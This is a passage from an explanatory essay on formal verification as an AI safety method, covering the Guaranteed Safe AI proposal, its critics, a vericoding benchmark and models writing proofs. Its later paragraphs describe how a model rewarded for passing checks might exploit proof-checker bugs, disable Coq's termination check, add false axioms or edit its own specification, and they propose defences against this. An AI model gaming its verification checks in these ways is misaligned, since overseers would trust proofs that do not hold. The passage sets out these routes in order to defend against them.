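*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to powerful AI systems, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a promise that harm will never occur.

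The proposal addresses a weakness of testing, because a proof holds whether or not the AI system recognises that it is being tested. If the verifier checks each proposed action, nobody has to understand how the system chose it.

Critics doubt that the world model can be good enough. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to symbols, and that strong guarantees about software do not carry over to the physical world, where nobody can model or measure everything that matters. For example, proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a model of the human body that biologists do not have.

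Proofs removed whole classes of errors from seL4 and CompCert, and the errors that remained were mostly where the software interacted with the outside world. An AI system that acts in the world has many more of these interactions. Littlewood and Rushby's C gives a rough measure of the problem. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the world model omits something that makes the system unsafe, a flawless proof cannot justify much more than 99% confidence that the system is safe.

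What the proposal can achieve therefore depends on the task. It looks feasible for refunds, access to files and changes to a database, where everything relevant is in records a program can read. For medical advice or open-ended research, the world model and the specification would be the hardest parts to build, and a proof would not show whether they were right. A monitor could shut the system down when events depart from the model, but only if it detected the departure in time.

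### When an AI model writes the proof

Most software is unverified because proofs take so much work, but AI models are changing that. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models formal specifications and asked them to write programs with proofs that the programs met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, 44% in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant. The tasks were far smaller than seL4. Models have improved a great deal since these results appeared in September 2025, so the best models of late 2026 can probably achieve much higher rates.

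A proof from an unreliable author can be as good as any other, because the checker examines every step. If the refund agent's model made a mistake in its proof of the payment rule, the checker would reject the proof and the model could try again. Retrying a proof does little harm, unlike retrying a payment. Models could also repair proofs after each change to the code, a task that took the seL4 team so much time.

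A model that makes thousands of attempts at a proof may come across a flaw in the proof checker. Monniaux and Boulmé report that Coq, the checker used for CompCert, has had about one critical bug a year. They consider it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would exploit such a bug by accident, and assume that they would not do so on purpose. It is less safe to assume this of a model whose training rewarded it for passing checks.

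A user can cheat more easily by switching off Coq's check that functions terminate or by adding a false axiom. Switching off the check takes one command, after which the user can prove a contradiction, and from it any statement. A false axiom might state that some whole number is both at least 0 and below 0. A separate checker lists the safeguards that a user has switched off. The shop should run this checker, reject any axiom the shop has not approved, and keep the specification where the model cannot edit it.

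If the model writes both the specification and the code, it can make the same mistake in both, and the proof will still pass. For the payment rule, a person can catch such a mistake by reading a two-line specification: the payee is the card that paid for the order, and the order belongs to the customer who logged in.
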